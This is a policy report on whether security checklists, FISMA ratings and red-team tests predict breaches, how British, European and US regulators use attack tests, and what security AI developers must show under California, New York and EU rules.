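### Was the list too short, or did people carry it out badly?

When a required safeguard is missing or broken, the remedy is to check that the existing safeguards work and to give staff the time and authority to repair them. Adding requirements won't help much, and it creates more paperwork for an organization that already can't keep up. When every safeguard works as required and an attacker still gets in, the requirements have to change, because stricter checking would only enforce a rule that doesn't work.

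NIST's definition of an effective control helps distinguish failures of implementation from insufficient requirements. If people set up a control incorrectly, or it doesn't operate as intended, the implementation failed. If the control meets every requirement and attackers still succeed, the requirements were insufficient.

| What testers or auditors found | More likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
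| Two powerful accounts outside the identity system, with passwords more than eight years old (SILENTSHIELD) | Bad implementation | Find every account and bring it under the system |
| No EDR on the machines of one network, though its security plan listed the protection (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Bad implementation | Check the machines as well as the plan |
| Easy passwords that satisfied the complexity rule (Interior) | Insufficient rule | Reject common passwords |
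| No search for hidden intruders, because the standard made it optional (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Insufficient list | Require threat hunting on sensitive networks |
| Trust links that led into other agencies (SILENTSHIELD) | Some of both | Strengthen the passwords, and test routes between agencies |

The red-team test of the Census Bureau supports the first explanation, bad implementation. The Commerce IG matched its findings to controls that federal rules already required. If the bureau had implemented those controls properly, the testers would at least have needed a different route.

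Much of the repair work after the agency failed the SILENTSHIELD attack test also consisted of checklist items. The agency removed unneeded service accounts, which programs use to log in, cutting the total by more than 30 percent. It changed passwords, began applying an existing set of settings recommended by the Defense Department, and rebuilt some servers from scratch.

But findings are easy to match to controls after a break-in. NIST's catalogue has more than a thousand controls and optional additions, and some are very broad, so an auditor can usually find one that covers whatever went wrong. IGs also write most of their findings by comparing an agency with its requirements, so a weakness that broke no rule is less likely to become a finding. A fairer question is whether implementing the list exactly as written before the attack would have stopped it.

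The answer is probably no for Interior's passwords. KPMG audited the department against the fourth revision of NIST's catalogue, which required agencies to enforce a complexity rule but let them choose the rule. An agency could choose one that "Password1234!" satisfied. NIST had already fixed this in the fifth revision, published in 2020, which requires agencies to keep a list of common and compromised passwords and reject any new password on it.

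The usual lists may also leave out some cloud protections. In the 2026 comparison, neither organization had turned on a Microsoft feature that limits how programs, rather than people, can log in to cloud services. Neither had a process for canceling stolen access tokens, which keep a user logged in. The utility had these gaps even though its staff were quick and alert, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Both organizations may still have overlooked the same requirement.

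Bad implementation seems to explain more of the known break-ins than missing requirements do. Old passwords, late repairs and unread alerts recur, and all are problems that standards writers would have anticipated. The count is biased toward such failures, because auditors look for broken rules and testers who get in through an old password have no need to look for a less familiar weakness.

Unanswered alarms are hard to assign to either explanation. A regulator could require staff to review their alerts, and many organizations already have such a rule. But the government body's staff did review the alerts about the system they couldn't identify. They could have followed the rule by reviewing the alerts and marking them as false, which would have left the testers in place.

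## Do ratings or red-team results predict who will be breached?

Nobody seems to have shown that a FISMA rating or a red-team result predicts which agencies real attackers will break into. There is some evidence that organizations with basic security controls suffer fewer ordinary attacks, and some attack tests seem to distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones. But answering the question properly would require a study that followed rated and tested agencies for years and counted their breaches, and no such study is public.

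It is hard to tell whether ratings or red-team results predict breaches, partly because serious breaches are rare. Agencies reported 32,543 security incidents in fiscal 2021, but only seven were major, according to the White House. Several of the seven came from the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in software that many agencies used to monitor their networks. An agency's rating that year could hardly have predicted a breach of this kind, because inspectors general didn't count their supplier metrics toward the ratings until 2022, according to CIGIE.

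### The inspectors general tested their own verdicts

CIGIE analyzed ratings data from fiscal 2020 to 2022 using logistic regression, which estimates how a yes-or-no outcome depends on other factors. When an agency's score for "protect" was one level higher, its IG was 3.32 times more likely to call the whole program effective. For "detect" the figure was 3.49, though only in 2021 and 2022. Logistic regression normally produces odds, so 3.32 probably means that an agency with a 50 percent chance of an effective rating would have a 77 percent chance if its "protect" score were one level higher.

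This is mildly reassuring, since an intruder meets the defenses in those two functions first. But the outcome in the regression is the IG's own verdict, which IGs base partly on the function scores. The result therefore describes how IGs reach their verdicts, and it would look the same if the ratings had no connection with break-ins.

The scores for the "respond" function are a reason to doubt the ratings. Large agencies averaged 3.58 on it between 2020 and 2023, and it was the only function in which their average reached an effective level. It includes a metric on detecting and analyzing incidents, yet red teams have gone unnoticed for weeks or months at several large agencies. Those agencies may be unrepresentative, but the mismatch is in detection, where attack tests provide the most direct evidence.

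### Fewer reported incidents can mean worse security

Officials have sometimes cited incident counts as evidence that the ratings work. The government's report for fiscal 2019, quoted in Security Magazine, noted that incidents had fallen 8 percent in a year, from 31,107 to 28,581, and called this "correlated with the continued maturation" of agencies' programs. The number of agencies with the top rating for managing risk had risen from 62 to 72. But the correlation didn't last long, because by fiscal 2021 there were more incidents than in 2018.

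A more basic problem is that an agency can only report the incidents it notices. If one agency suffers 10 intrusions and detects 8, while another suffers 20 and detects 4, the second reports half as many incidents even though it is much less secure.

*Information Security Trust and Outcomes* (Stiles, 2018) describes a company, called YZ, where something like this may have happened. YZ had to meet FISMA's requirements, and between 2014 and 2015 it cut its security team from six people to three. Employees reported 10 possible privacy and security incidents in 2015, down from 38, while penetration testers' findings rose from 89 to 95. The whole company was shrinking, but the number of reports per employee also fell by about two-thirds. A manager who looked only at the reports might have concluded that the smaller team was doing a better job.

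In *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, Pang and Tanriverdi (2017) made the most direct attempt to link ratings with outcomes. For 23 large agencies, they compared incident counts from fiscal 2012 to 2015 with the compliance scores, from 0 to 100, that inspectors general (IGs) gave in those years. They had 91 yearly observations and controlled for agencies' size, budgets and functions, among other things. They concluded that good security management, as IGs scored it, reduced the harm from old computer systems.

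Their example is lost, stolen or confiscated equipment, such as laptops. For an agency with average spending on new IT, their published coefficients imply that ten extra points were associated with 19 to 35 percent fewer such incidents. The range is wide because the table rounds the coefficients. The same calculation gives 15 to 33 percent fewer malware infections. For unauthorized access as a whole, the range runs from 19 percent fewer incidents to 2 percent more.

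These figures are the best statistical evidence in favor of the federal ratings, but there are several reasons not to lean on them:

- The study compares each agency with itself over time. It can suggest that an agency had fewer incidents in years when its score was higher, but not that high-scoring agencies were safer than low-scoring ones.
- The scores and incidents are from the same year, so an IG may have lowered a score because of a bad incident.
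- About 30 percent of the average agency's incidents involved paper documents rather than computers.
- The statistical method works best with long series of data, and the study covers four years.

The study would also be hard to extend because in fiscal 2016 OMB stopped requiring agencies to report incidents that had no effect on their operations. The government's total of reported incidents fell from 77,183 to 30,899, but this 60 percent drop doesn't mean that security improved by that much.

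A little related evidence comes from health care. In a 2014 study cited by Pang and Tanriverdi, Kwon and Johnson found that security spending did more to prevent breaches when organizations made it before an incident than afterwards. This finding is about the timing of spending, so it doesn't show whether an organization that passes an audit is safer than one that fails.

### Britain's evidence from insurance claims

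The strongest evidence for a checklist comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies that organizations have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection, and prompt updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organization assesses itself and an outside body checks the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical testing.

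For its *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organizations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had. The researchers mostly asked for opinions. They didn't try to measure successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and victims are often reluctant to disclose them. Of the certified organizations, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the organizations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

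The two groups were also recruited differently. Certification bodies sent the survey link to their own customers, while the researchers reached most of the comparison group by phone, and only 6 percent of those they called took part.

Insurance claims are a better measure than opinions. Pye Tait Consulting cites an official figure that organizations with the Cyber Essentials certificate made 80 percent fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same insurance policy. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister later put the difference at 92 percent and concluded that the scheme was working.

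Certification might explain the difference in claims, but careful organizations may also be more likely to get certified. The Record reported that fewer than 1 percent of eligible British organizations held a certificate in early 2024, so the certified ones are an unusual group. About three-quarters of those in Pye Tait Consulting's survey had also taken security measures beyond the five controls. Those measures, or the kind of manager who takes them, could account for some of the difference.

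On the other hand, 35 percent of the certified organizations gave government contracts as their main reason for first joining the scheme. Because they had to join, prudence alone is less likely to explain such a large gap. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also describes a network of about 2,800 firms that had roughly 80 percent fewer incidents after certification. That figure has no comparison group, so we can't tell how much incidents would have fallen without certification.

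On balance, the controls probably prevent a good share of ordinary cybercrime, which is all the scheme aims to do. The NCSC compares the attacks it covers to a thief checking whether a front door is unlocked. The scheme doesn't address advanced attacks on a chosen target, which are what a red team simulates when it imitates a foreign intelligence service. A checklist that predicts insurance claims very well could therefore still be a very poor predictor of espionage.

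Individual breaches are weaker evidence against security ratings than they seem. In 2017 attackers obtained the financial profiles of more than 145 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax. According to Stiles, Equifax advertised an authorization to operate under FISMA's standards and two other security certifications during the attack and the investigation. Heartland, a payment processor that lost card data in 2008, had passed its industry's security assessments for years, but the assessors had missed the flaw that attackers used.

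Both cases show that certified companies can still be breached, but not whether they are breached less often than others. To learn that, we'd need to count the certified companies that nobody broke into. It is also unclear whether Equifax's authorization covered the system the attackers entered.

### When almost everyone gets penetrated

Red-team results have a different weakness as predictors. If red teams nearly always get in, their success at a particular agency is little evidence that it is more likely than others to be breached.

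In a hypothetical government, 600 of the 1,000 agencies have effective security. Attackers succeed against 95 percent of those 600 and 99 percent of the other 400.

| | Penetrated | Kept the attackers out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective security | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Ineffective security | 396 | 4 | 400 |
| All agencies | 966 | 34 | 1,000 |

Before the test, an agency has a 60 percent chance of being effective. Attackers penetrate 966 of every 1,000 agencies, and 570 of those are effective, or 59 percent. A successful break-in therefore lowers our estimate by only one percentage point. Keeping the attackers out would be much stronger evidence, but only 34 agencies in 1,000 manage it. Of those, 30 are effective, or 88 percent.

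Now suppose that the testers also record whether the defenders notice them within a week, and that half of the effective agencies notice but only a tenth of the others do. Then 300 effective agencies and 40 ineffective ones notice the testers. An agency that notices them has a 300 in 340 chance of being effective, which is again 88 percent, but the test now provides evidence this strong for ten times as many agencies. For an agency that doesn't notice them, the chance falls to 45 percent. Recording whether defenders notice makes the test far more useful, even though the testers are as successful as before.

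The real rates are unknown, and the change is only one point because the rates I chose, 95 and 99 percent, are close together. If attackers succeeded against 50 percent of effective agencies and 99 percent of the rest, a simple pass-or-fail result would be quite informative.

Besides time to detection, testers can record which goals they reached and how much help they needed. Those records would distinguish the Census Bureau, which had to give its testers initial access, from the trucking safety agency, which testers entered from outside.

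Ratings lose information in the same way. GAO found that OMB's two ratings, "effective" and "not effective", were imprecise and didn't clearly distinguish agencies' progress. An agency that averages 3.4 and one that averages 1.5 will usually both be rated "not effective". The underlying scores are a better starting point for anyone looking for a link with breaches.

### Ten state Medicaid systems

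Some government testers already grade their results. Between August 2020 and December 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran penetration tests on the systems that ten states and territories use to process Medicaid claims and enroll patients. Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The testers attacked whatever they could reach from the internet and sent simulated phishing emails to some staff.

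HHS OIG's *Summary Report of Prior Office of Inspector General Penetration Tests* found that the states' controls were generally effective against unsophisticated or limited attacks, and that an attacker would probably need "a moderate to significant level of sophistication" to compromise the systems. The states detected some of the simulated attacks and missed others. In an earlier round of tests, from 2010 to 2012, the same office found that most of the states it tested lacked adequate controls.

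These results are evidence that attack tests don't always end in humiliation. They also show what kind of attacker the system can resist, which a regulator would want to know. A pass-or-fail test could easily have produced ten failures, since the testers reported 53 findings. More than half of the findings concerned four controls: protecting data in transit, fixing known flaws, checking what users type into web pages, and keeping error messages from revealing details useful to an attacker.

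The grades are still rough, because "moderate to significant" covers a wide range of attackers and reflects the testers' judgment rather than a measurement. An intruder who started inside the network might have had a much easier time, as at the Census Bureau. The tests also can't be compared with FISMA ratings, because states run these systems and HHS's own rating doesn't cover them.

Illinois offers the only visible hint of whether the test results predicted breaches. Its test took place in August and September 2022, and the resulting HHS OIG report is titled *Illinois MMIS and E&E System Had Adequate Security Controls in Place*. The later summary lists a 2023 breach of Illinois eligibility data that affected 41,000 people. Nothing published connects that breach to a weakness that the testers found or missed. A single breach after a decent result wouldn't refute the test, because a system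 with adequate controls can still be breached.

The two measures agree for HHS, which has received six failing FISMA ratings in a row. In fiscal 2025 none of its six functions reached level 4, according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance* (2026). Its core metrics were rated level 3 overall and its supplemental metrics level 1. The inspector general had also run penetration tests at eight of the department's divisions and concluded that their controls needed improvement. GovForum's *Summary Report for OIG Penetration Testing of Eight HHS Operating Division Networks* quotes the list of weak areas, which includes access control and software patching.

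This fits the view that a bad rating goes with weak defenses. But those tests probably took place before the run of failing ratings began, and a list of vulnerabilities doesn't show how far an intruder would have got.

### The public sees an unusual set of tests

Suppose testers attack 100 agencies and get into 70. If 40 percent of the successes become public but only 10 percent of the failures do, outsiders will hear about 28 successes and 3 failures. They will think that testers succeed about 90 percent of the time.

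Nobody knows the true percentages, and the published results could look better than the full set, because officials have the most reason to keep the worst results secret.

The choice of targets also affects the results. The Social Security Administration and both organizations in CISA's 2026 comparison asked for their tests. An agency might volunteer because it is proud of its defenses or because it is worried about them, so it's hard to guess which way volunteering biases the results. Inspectors general choose their own targets, and HHS OIG chose the Medicaid systems because criminals had been attacking them. Those systems are therefore a poor guide to ones that criminals ignore.

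### A study that could settle it

The missing study would compare ratings with the results of attack tests across many agencies. Researchers would choose agencies at random, including small ones with good ratings. They would record each rating before the test, so that a break-in couldn't influence it, and run the test within a few months. Every agency would face equally skilled testers with the same amount of time. The testers would grade each test by whether they got in from outside, what help they needed, which goals they reached, and how long it took anyone to notice.

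This part wouldn't need a large sample. If agencies rated effective noticed the testers in half of the tests and other agencies noticed them in a tenth, about 20 tests in each group would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller difference would take more tests. The Pentagon's test office drew on more than 50 assessments in fiscal 2018 alone, so 40 tests over several years seems achievable.

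Linking either measure to real breaches would be much harder. Suppose that 5 percent of agencies rated effective and 10 percent of the others suffer a major breach each year. That would be about six breaches a year among 86 agencies. To have the same 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 880 yearly observations. That is more than ten years of data from every agency that IGs rate, and the scoring method has changed several times in the last ten years.

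A follow-up study would also have to treat repaired systems differently from unrepaired ones, because a bad test result can prompt an agency to fix its weaknesses, which may then reduce breaches. By May 2025, the states had carried out 13 of the 27 recommendations from the Medicaid tests. The study should also give more weight to breaches that outsiders discovered, since their discovery depends less on how alert the agency was.

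The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which reached its fifth round in 2025, is a partial model for research on this question. It tracks how organizations change their security practices and looks for links between those changes and the likelihood and impact of incidents. Because it relies on what organizations report about themselves, it misses intrusions they didn't notice, as the American counts do.

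Much of the material for the first part already exists in the United States. The White House publishes ratings for named agencies every year, and CISA and the inspectors general hold the test results. They could match the ratings to the test results privately and publish only the totals, much as CIGIE removed agencies' names before it analyzed their ratings.

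## How have regulators made attack tests part of supervision?

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union make important banks undergo months of simulated attacks. They then supervise the repairs, but they don't fail a bank because the attackers succeeded. US nuclear regulators are stricter, and expect a power plant's guards to stop an attacker with defined capabilities. A regulator that wants to require attack tests therefore has to decide whether organizations must only undergo the test or must also stop the attackers.

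### Three kinds of rule

The Regulatory Review's *Types of Regulation* (2016), which draws on the work of the law professor Cary Coglianese, lists three main approaches to regulation. In fire safety, for example, a "command and control" rule might require a factory to install a sprinkler every few meters. A performance-based rule might require that a fire not spread beyond one room within an hour, and let the owner decide how. A management-based rule would require the owner to study the factory's fire risks, then write and follow a plan to reduce them.

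According to The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design*, Coglianese considers rules of the first kind appropriate when organizations share a fairly stable risk. Some cybersecurity risks fit this description, such as default passwords, which everyone should change. Others shift as attackers learn, which is why the Interior Department's password rule stopped working.

Performance-based rules need a result that the regulator can observe. In cybersecurity, the desired result is that nobody steals or damages anything important, but serious breaches are rare and victims can take months to notice them.

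*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that management-based rules can work well when organizations differ a lot and their results are hard to monitor. Both conditions hold for federal cybersecurity. But the paper also warns that such rules involve regulators much more deeply in how an organization works, partly because it is unclear what counts as "good management". The Federal Reserve Board has had this problem, as its rating fell partly because evaluators changed what they were looking for.

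FISMA is mostly management-based, because inspectors general judge how well an agency runs its security program. Some of its controls are prescriptive, such as a requirement to install a particular kind of monitoring software.

A red-team test measures a result, so a rule requiring an agency to keep a red team away from its most sensitive data would be performance-based. A rule that only requires the agency to undergo the test and act on the findings is still management-based, though it gives managers and regulators much better evidence than a document review. The main financial schemes use this second kind of rule.

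### How Britain tests a bank

The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have run a testing scheme called CBEST since 2014. It covers banks, insurers, asset managers, and the companies that run financial markets and payment systems. The regulators choose most of the firms they test. A firm can also ask for a test, and the regulators can request one after a security incident.

According to the Bank of England's 2024 guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the firm first forms a control group of a few senior people who manage the test and are supposed to be the only staff who know about it. The regulator names the services whose failure would do the most harm, and the control group proposes the computer systems that support them. The regulator and the control group then agree on what the attackers will try to do to each system, such as steal its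 data or make it unavailable.

The firm hires an accredited threat intelligence company, which spends about ten weeks studying who might attack the firm and what those attackers could discover about it, such as an exposed server or leaked confidential documents. The company uses this information to write realistic scenarios. A second accredited provider, which does the penetration testing, turns the scenarios into a plan of attack, which everyone discusses with the regulator at a workshop.

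The testing phase takes about 14 weeks, including planning and review. The testers attack the firm's live systems and usually report to the control group and the regulator every week. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can use the remaining time to test the inner defenses. The Census Bureau gave its testers similar help. CBEST testers have to record any leg-up in their report, so readers can tell which results depended on help.

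After the attack, the testers interview the firm's defenders and score how well they detected and responded to it. They also tell the regulator how far they got in each scenario and what they think they could have done with more time. These findings are more informative than a simple verdict, as were the graded results from the state Medicaid systems. A CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months on average, and the regulator then tracks the repairs for another 6 to 12 months or longer.

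The Bank of England states that CBEST is "not a pass/fail test". This gives firms less reason to cheat, though they still have some. The CBEST guide tells testers to report a firm to the regulator if they suspect that it has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its security staff, or pressed for a more positive report. If testers manipulate the process, firms must report them to CREST, which accredits the testers.

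### The European version

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Authorities can choose whether to adopt it, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), made this kind of test compulsory for important financial firms from January 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. Public authorities choose which firms to test, starting from a list that includes the most important banks, large insurers, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. They can exempt listed firms whose risks don't justify a test, and add others.

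The European Central Bank (ECB) is the authority in charge of attack tests for the banks it supervises directly. Its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) says that a selected bank must undergo a test at least every three years, unless the ECB changes the interval.

The process is much like CBEST, but the Commission's regulation specifies more of the details. The attack must last at least 12 weeks and include at least three scenarios. The threat intelligence provider must come from outside the firm. The firm may use its own employees as testers if the authority approves, but it must use outside testers for every third test.

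Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the testers and defenders replay it together, step by step. The firm later sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must state the root cause, who is responsible for the repair, and the risk of leaving the weakness in place.

The authority then issues an attestation if the firm ran the test according to the rules. A bank could receive one even if the testers took control of every targeted system, and could be refused one despite stopping every attack if someone had told the defenders about the test. In serious cases the ECB can make a bank repeat the test. Because an attestation depends on how the test was run, it is weak evidence that a bank is secure. A customer who treats it as a security certificate makes the same mistake as someone who assumes that an authorized federal system has no known weaknesses.

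The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) also describes the test as a way for firms to learn, rather than something they pass or fail. The Commission tries to protect this purpose by encouraging authorities, during a test, to separate the officials who oversee it from those who supervise the bank. A bank may be more candid with an official who isn't also deciding whether to penalize it.

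### What the latest tests found

After a decade of CBEST, testers still rely heavily on basic weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarizes 13 assessments, in which testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, accounts with too much access, and poorly tuned alerts. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders, and some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. The Commerce Department's testers exploited the same help-desk weakness at the Bureau of Industry and Security.

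The regulators counted 469 successful tactics across the 13 assessments, or about 36 per firm. One intrusion uses many tactics, so this isn't the number of times the testers took over each firm. The Bank doesn't report how many firms noticed the testers or how many targets the testers reached, so we can't calculate a success rate or tell whether British firms are doing better than they were in 2014.

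The firms rated themselves more favorably. On average, their scores for threat intelligence (how well they collect and use information about attackers) exceeded their targets in every area. This is another example of a good maturity score alongside exploitable weaknesses. It doesn't contradict the test results, because a firm can understand attackers well and still have weak passwords.

The European tests are too new to have a comparable record. The Commission's regulation took effect in July 2025, and a firm has up to six months after being told about a test to submit the test's scope. Intelligence gathering then takes about 4 weeks, the attack at least 12, the joint replay up to 10 and the repair plan up to 8 more. A firm that was told about its test in July 2025 and took the full time allowed, with a 12-week attack, would deliver its repair plan around September 2026.

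### Cloud services and nuclear plants

The US government combines a large checklist with attack tests. FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, requires a service whose failure would do moderate harm to meet more than 300 controls from NIST's catalogue. Independent assessors check the controls and run a penetration test every year. The test must cover specific attack routes, such as sending phishing emails to the provider's staff and trying to get from one customer's data to another's.

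In 2023, FedRAMP also began requiring red-team exercises for moderate- and high-impact services. NIST's standard baselines leave these exercises optional. A provider must record and fix the weaknesses found, normally within 30 days for the most serious ones, but it doesn't have to defeat the red team.

The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Providers demonstrate a shorter list of "key security indicators", and automated evidence replaces much of the written description of controls. The program tried this on low-impact services, then on moderate-impact ones, and planned wider use in 2026. Automated checks could catch a dangerous change within hours instead of at the next yearly assessment. But it is much easier for software to confirm that a provider records alerts than that someone understands them, so the redesign doesn't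 remove the need for attack tests.

Nuclear power plants are the clearest case of organizations that must defeat a mock attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, known as the "design basis threat". At least every three years, a mock attack force uses laser gear instead of live ammunition and tries to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor. The plant knows roughly when this "force-on-force" exercise will happen, partly for safety. If the exercise reveals a serious weakness, the plant must add protection immediately, before making a permanent repair. This is close to a performance-based rule, and it works partly because the commission can specify the attackers' numbers, weapons and training. A cybersecurity regulator would find it harder to write such a definition and would have to revise it more often,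 since one new hacking tool can suddenly make attackers more capable.

### Practical problems and their remedies

Attack tests have several practical problems, and the British and European schemes address each one. The table draws on rules and guidance from the Bank of England, the European Commission and the European Central Bank.

| Problem | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Testers may lack skill | Britain accredits companies and certifies individuals; the EU requires a manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each | Experience is only a rough guide to skill |
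| The scope may be too narrow | Authorities choose the services to test or approve the scope, and testers can get leg-ups | Some attacks, such as physical ones in Britain, may be off limits |
| Defenders may get a warning | Only a small control team knows, and it uses a code name | The firm's leaders know months ahead |
| Tests may damage live systems | The control team can halt the test, and testers stop before causing deliberate damage | Nobody learns how well the firm would survive a destructive attack |
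| Tests cost a lot | Only important firms have to take them, usually every three years in the EU, and related firms can share one | Firms go untested for long periods |
| Results are dangerous to publish | British regulators publish anonymous summaries | Customers can't judge a particular firm |
| Firms may not repair the weaknesses | Firms write a repair plan and supervisors follow it up | A firm can complete the plan without removing the risk |

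The remedy for advance warning is good at keeping the defenders unaware of a test, but a control team that hears about it months ahead could quietly fix weaknesses first. CBEST partly solves this problem. If the threat intelligence company finds a major weakness, the firm may repair it at once, but it must tell the regulator, and the testers can act as if the weakness were still there. This makes the firm safer without making the test easier to pass. The rule doesn't cover weaknesses that the firm finds and repairs by itself, but a regulator has little reason to object if the prospect of a test leads a bank to fix its network.

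Testers can be predictable even when regulators require them to be skilled. In CISA's SILENTSHIELD test, the tested agency's defenders had learned to catch their usual red team but missed a new one. The Bank of England now strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments and says that regulators will ask for an explanation when they don't.

The long interval between tests is probably the most serious remaining weakness. A 12-week attack every three years covers only about 8 percent of the time, and a bank can replace much of its software before the testers return. The European Central Bank says the interval reflects the resources and costs involved, so more frequent tests would probably have to be smaller or cheaper. Britain moved toward such tests in 2024 with STAR-FS, a related scheme for a wider range of firms.

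The supervisors' follow-up is a big improvement on the Pentagon's record of unfixed findings. Even so, the latest CBEST summary warns firms to check, after installing a fix, that it works and reduces their exposure. It doesn't report what share of past findings firms have fixed. That share would be a better measure of CBEST's effect on bank security than another list of common weaknesses.

### Who has enough testers?

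The financial schemes also ease a shortage of government testers, because the firms hire private companies to do most of the work and the regulator needs far fewer people. The EU, for example, requires a test manager and at least one alternate for each test. The drawback is that the testers work for the organization they are attacking and may hope that it will hire them again. Accreditation and the duty to report manipulation limit this conflict of interest but can't eliminate it.

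CISA's testers don't rely for business on the organizations they test, but CISA tests only organizations that ask, Starks reports. It is unclear how many testers CISA has. In 2025, news stories reported that contractors, including members of its red team, had left. CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team. Both accounts could be true, since ending a contract isn't the same as laying off an employee, but it remains unclear whether CISA can still do as many tests as before.

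Inspectors general, who carried out or commissioned most of the civilian tests in the public record, have also lost staff. In May 2026 the average Cabinet department's IG office was 19 percent smaller than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The offices at the Treasury and the Department of Education shrank the most, by 31 and 28 percent. The Education IG's own staff broke into that department's network during a test in 2015.

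The Partnership, a nonprofit that campaigns for better government, also found that these offices issued 15 percent fewer audit reports on average in the first half of fiscal 2026 than in 2020–2024. This is weaker evidence of a lasting decline, because a government shutdown took up 43 of the period's 182 days and the count covers audits of every kind, not just cybersecurity. FISMA still requires IGs to evaluate their agencies every year, but it doesn't require most of their attack tests, so the tests will probably be easier to cut if staff remain scarce. The government could then end up relying more on ratings while becoming less able to check them.

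A legal requirement might not solve this. In December 2024, CISA issued a binding order that gave civilian agencies until June 2025 to adopt a set of secure cloud settings. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies (86 percent) missed the deadline. In February 2026, 78 of the 102 (76 percent) still hadn't fully complied. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce such orders.

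The failure rate may somewhat overstate the agencies' failings, because an agency that missed one required setting counts the same as one that missed all of them. But some of the missing protections were important, including a second form of identification at login. Progress was also slow. Ten more agencies complied in the eight months between the deadline and February, and at that rate the last would finish in about 2031.

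The order concerned settings, which are usually much easier to change than the weaknesses a red team finds. An agency that can ignore a deadline for turning on a login protection could also ignore a red team's report. European bank supervisors have more leverage, since they can make a bank repeat a badly run test and supervise it for years afterwards. A US regulator that wanted similar results would need the power to order tests, order repairs and penalize organizations that don't make those repairs.

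## What must AI labs show about their security today?

AI labs mostly have to publish a security policy and follow it. California already requires this of the largest developers, and New York will from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice requires more, including outside reviews and attack tests, but signing it is voluntary. None of these rules requires a lab to prove that a particular attacker would fail.

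The best-known target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Labs also have training secrets to protect, such as a cheaper way to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these secrets are spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. An intruder in a lab's internal systems might tamper with a model instead of stealing it. Possible attackers include hobbyists, criminal gangs, disloyal employees and foreign intelligence services.

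### What the rules ask for

| Rule | Proof of security it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published policy that the developer must follow | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published policy, much like California's | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | A stated goal and a list of safeguards, with outside reviews and attack tests among them | Voluntary; the law behind it is binding |

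SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

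The law doesn't specify those practices. A developer could promise to keep its weights on a few isolated machines, or promise much less. But breaking the promise is a violation, and so is making a materially false statement about keeping it. California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

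The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The developer doesn't have to have those third parties attack its network. It may also redact the published framework to protect its cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This is reasonable, but outsiders may not be able to judge the developer's security measures as a result.

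California's incident-reporting rule has a larger gap. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, but theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and hurt nobody, it would be a disaster for the lab's security, yet this clause wouldn't require the lab to report it. Researchers comparing AI labs by their reported incidents would therefore have even less data than those who study federal agencies.

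New York's law uses nearly the same words about model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it also generally requires that the incident caused actual harm.

The more important difference may be who is in charge. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department already requires most of the banks and insurers it supervises to run a penetration test every year. It could try to ask AI developers for similar evidence,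 though the act only calls for a policy.

### Europe's longer list

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. Following the code of practice is one way to meet that duty, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign can show compliance by other means. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce it was set to begin a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

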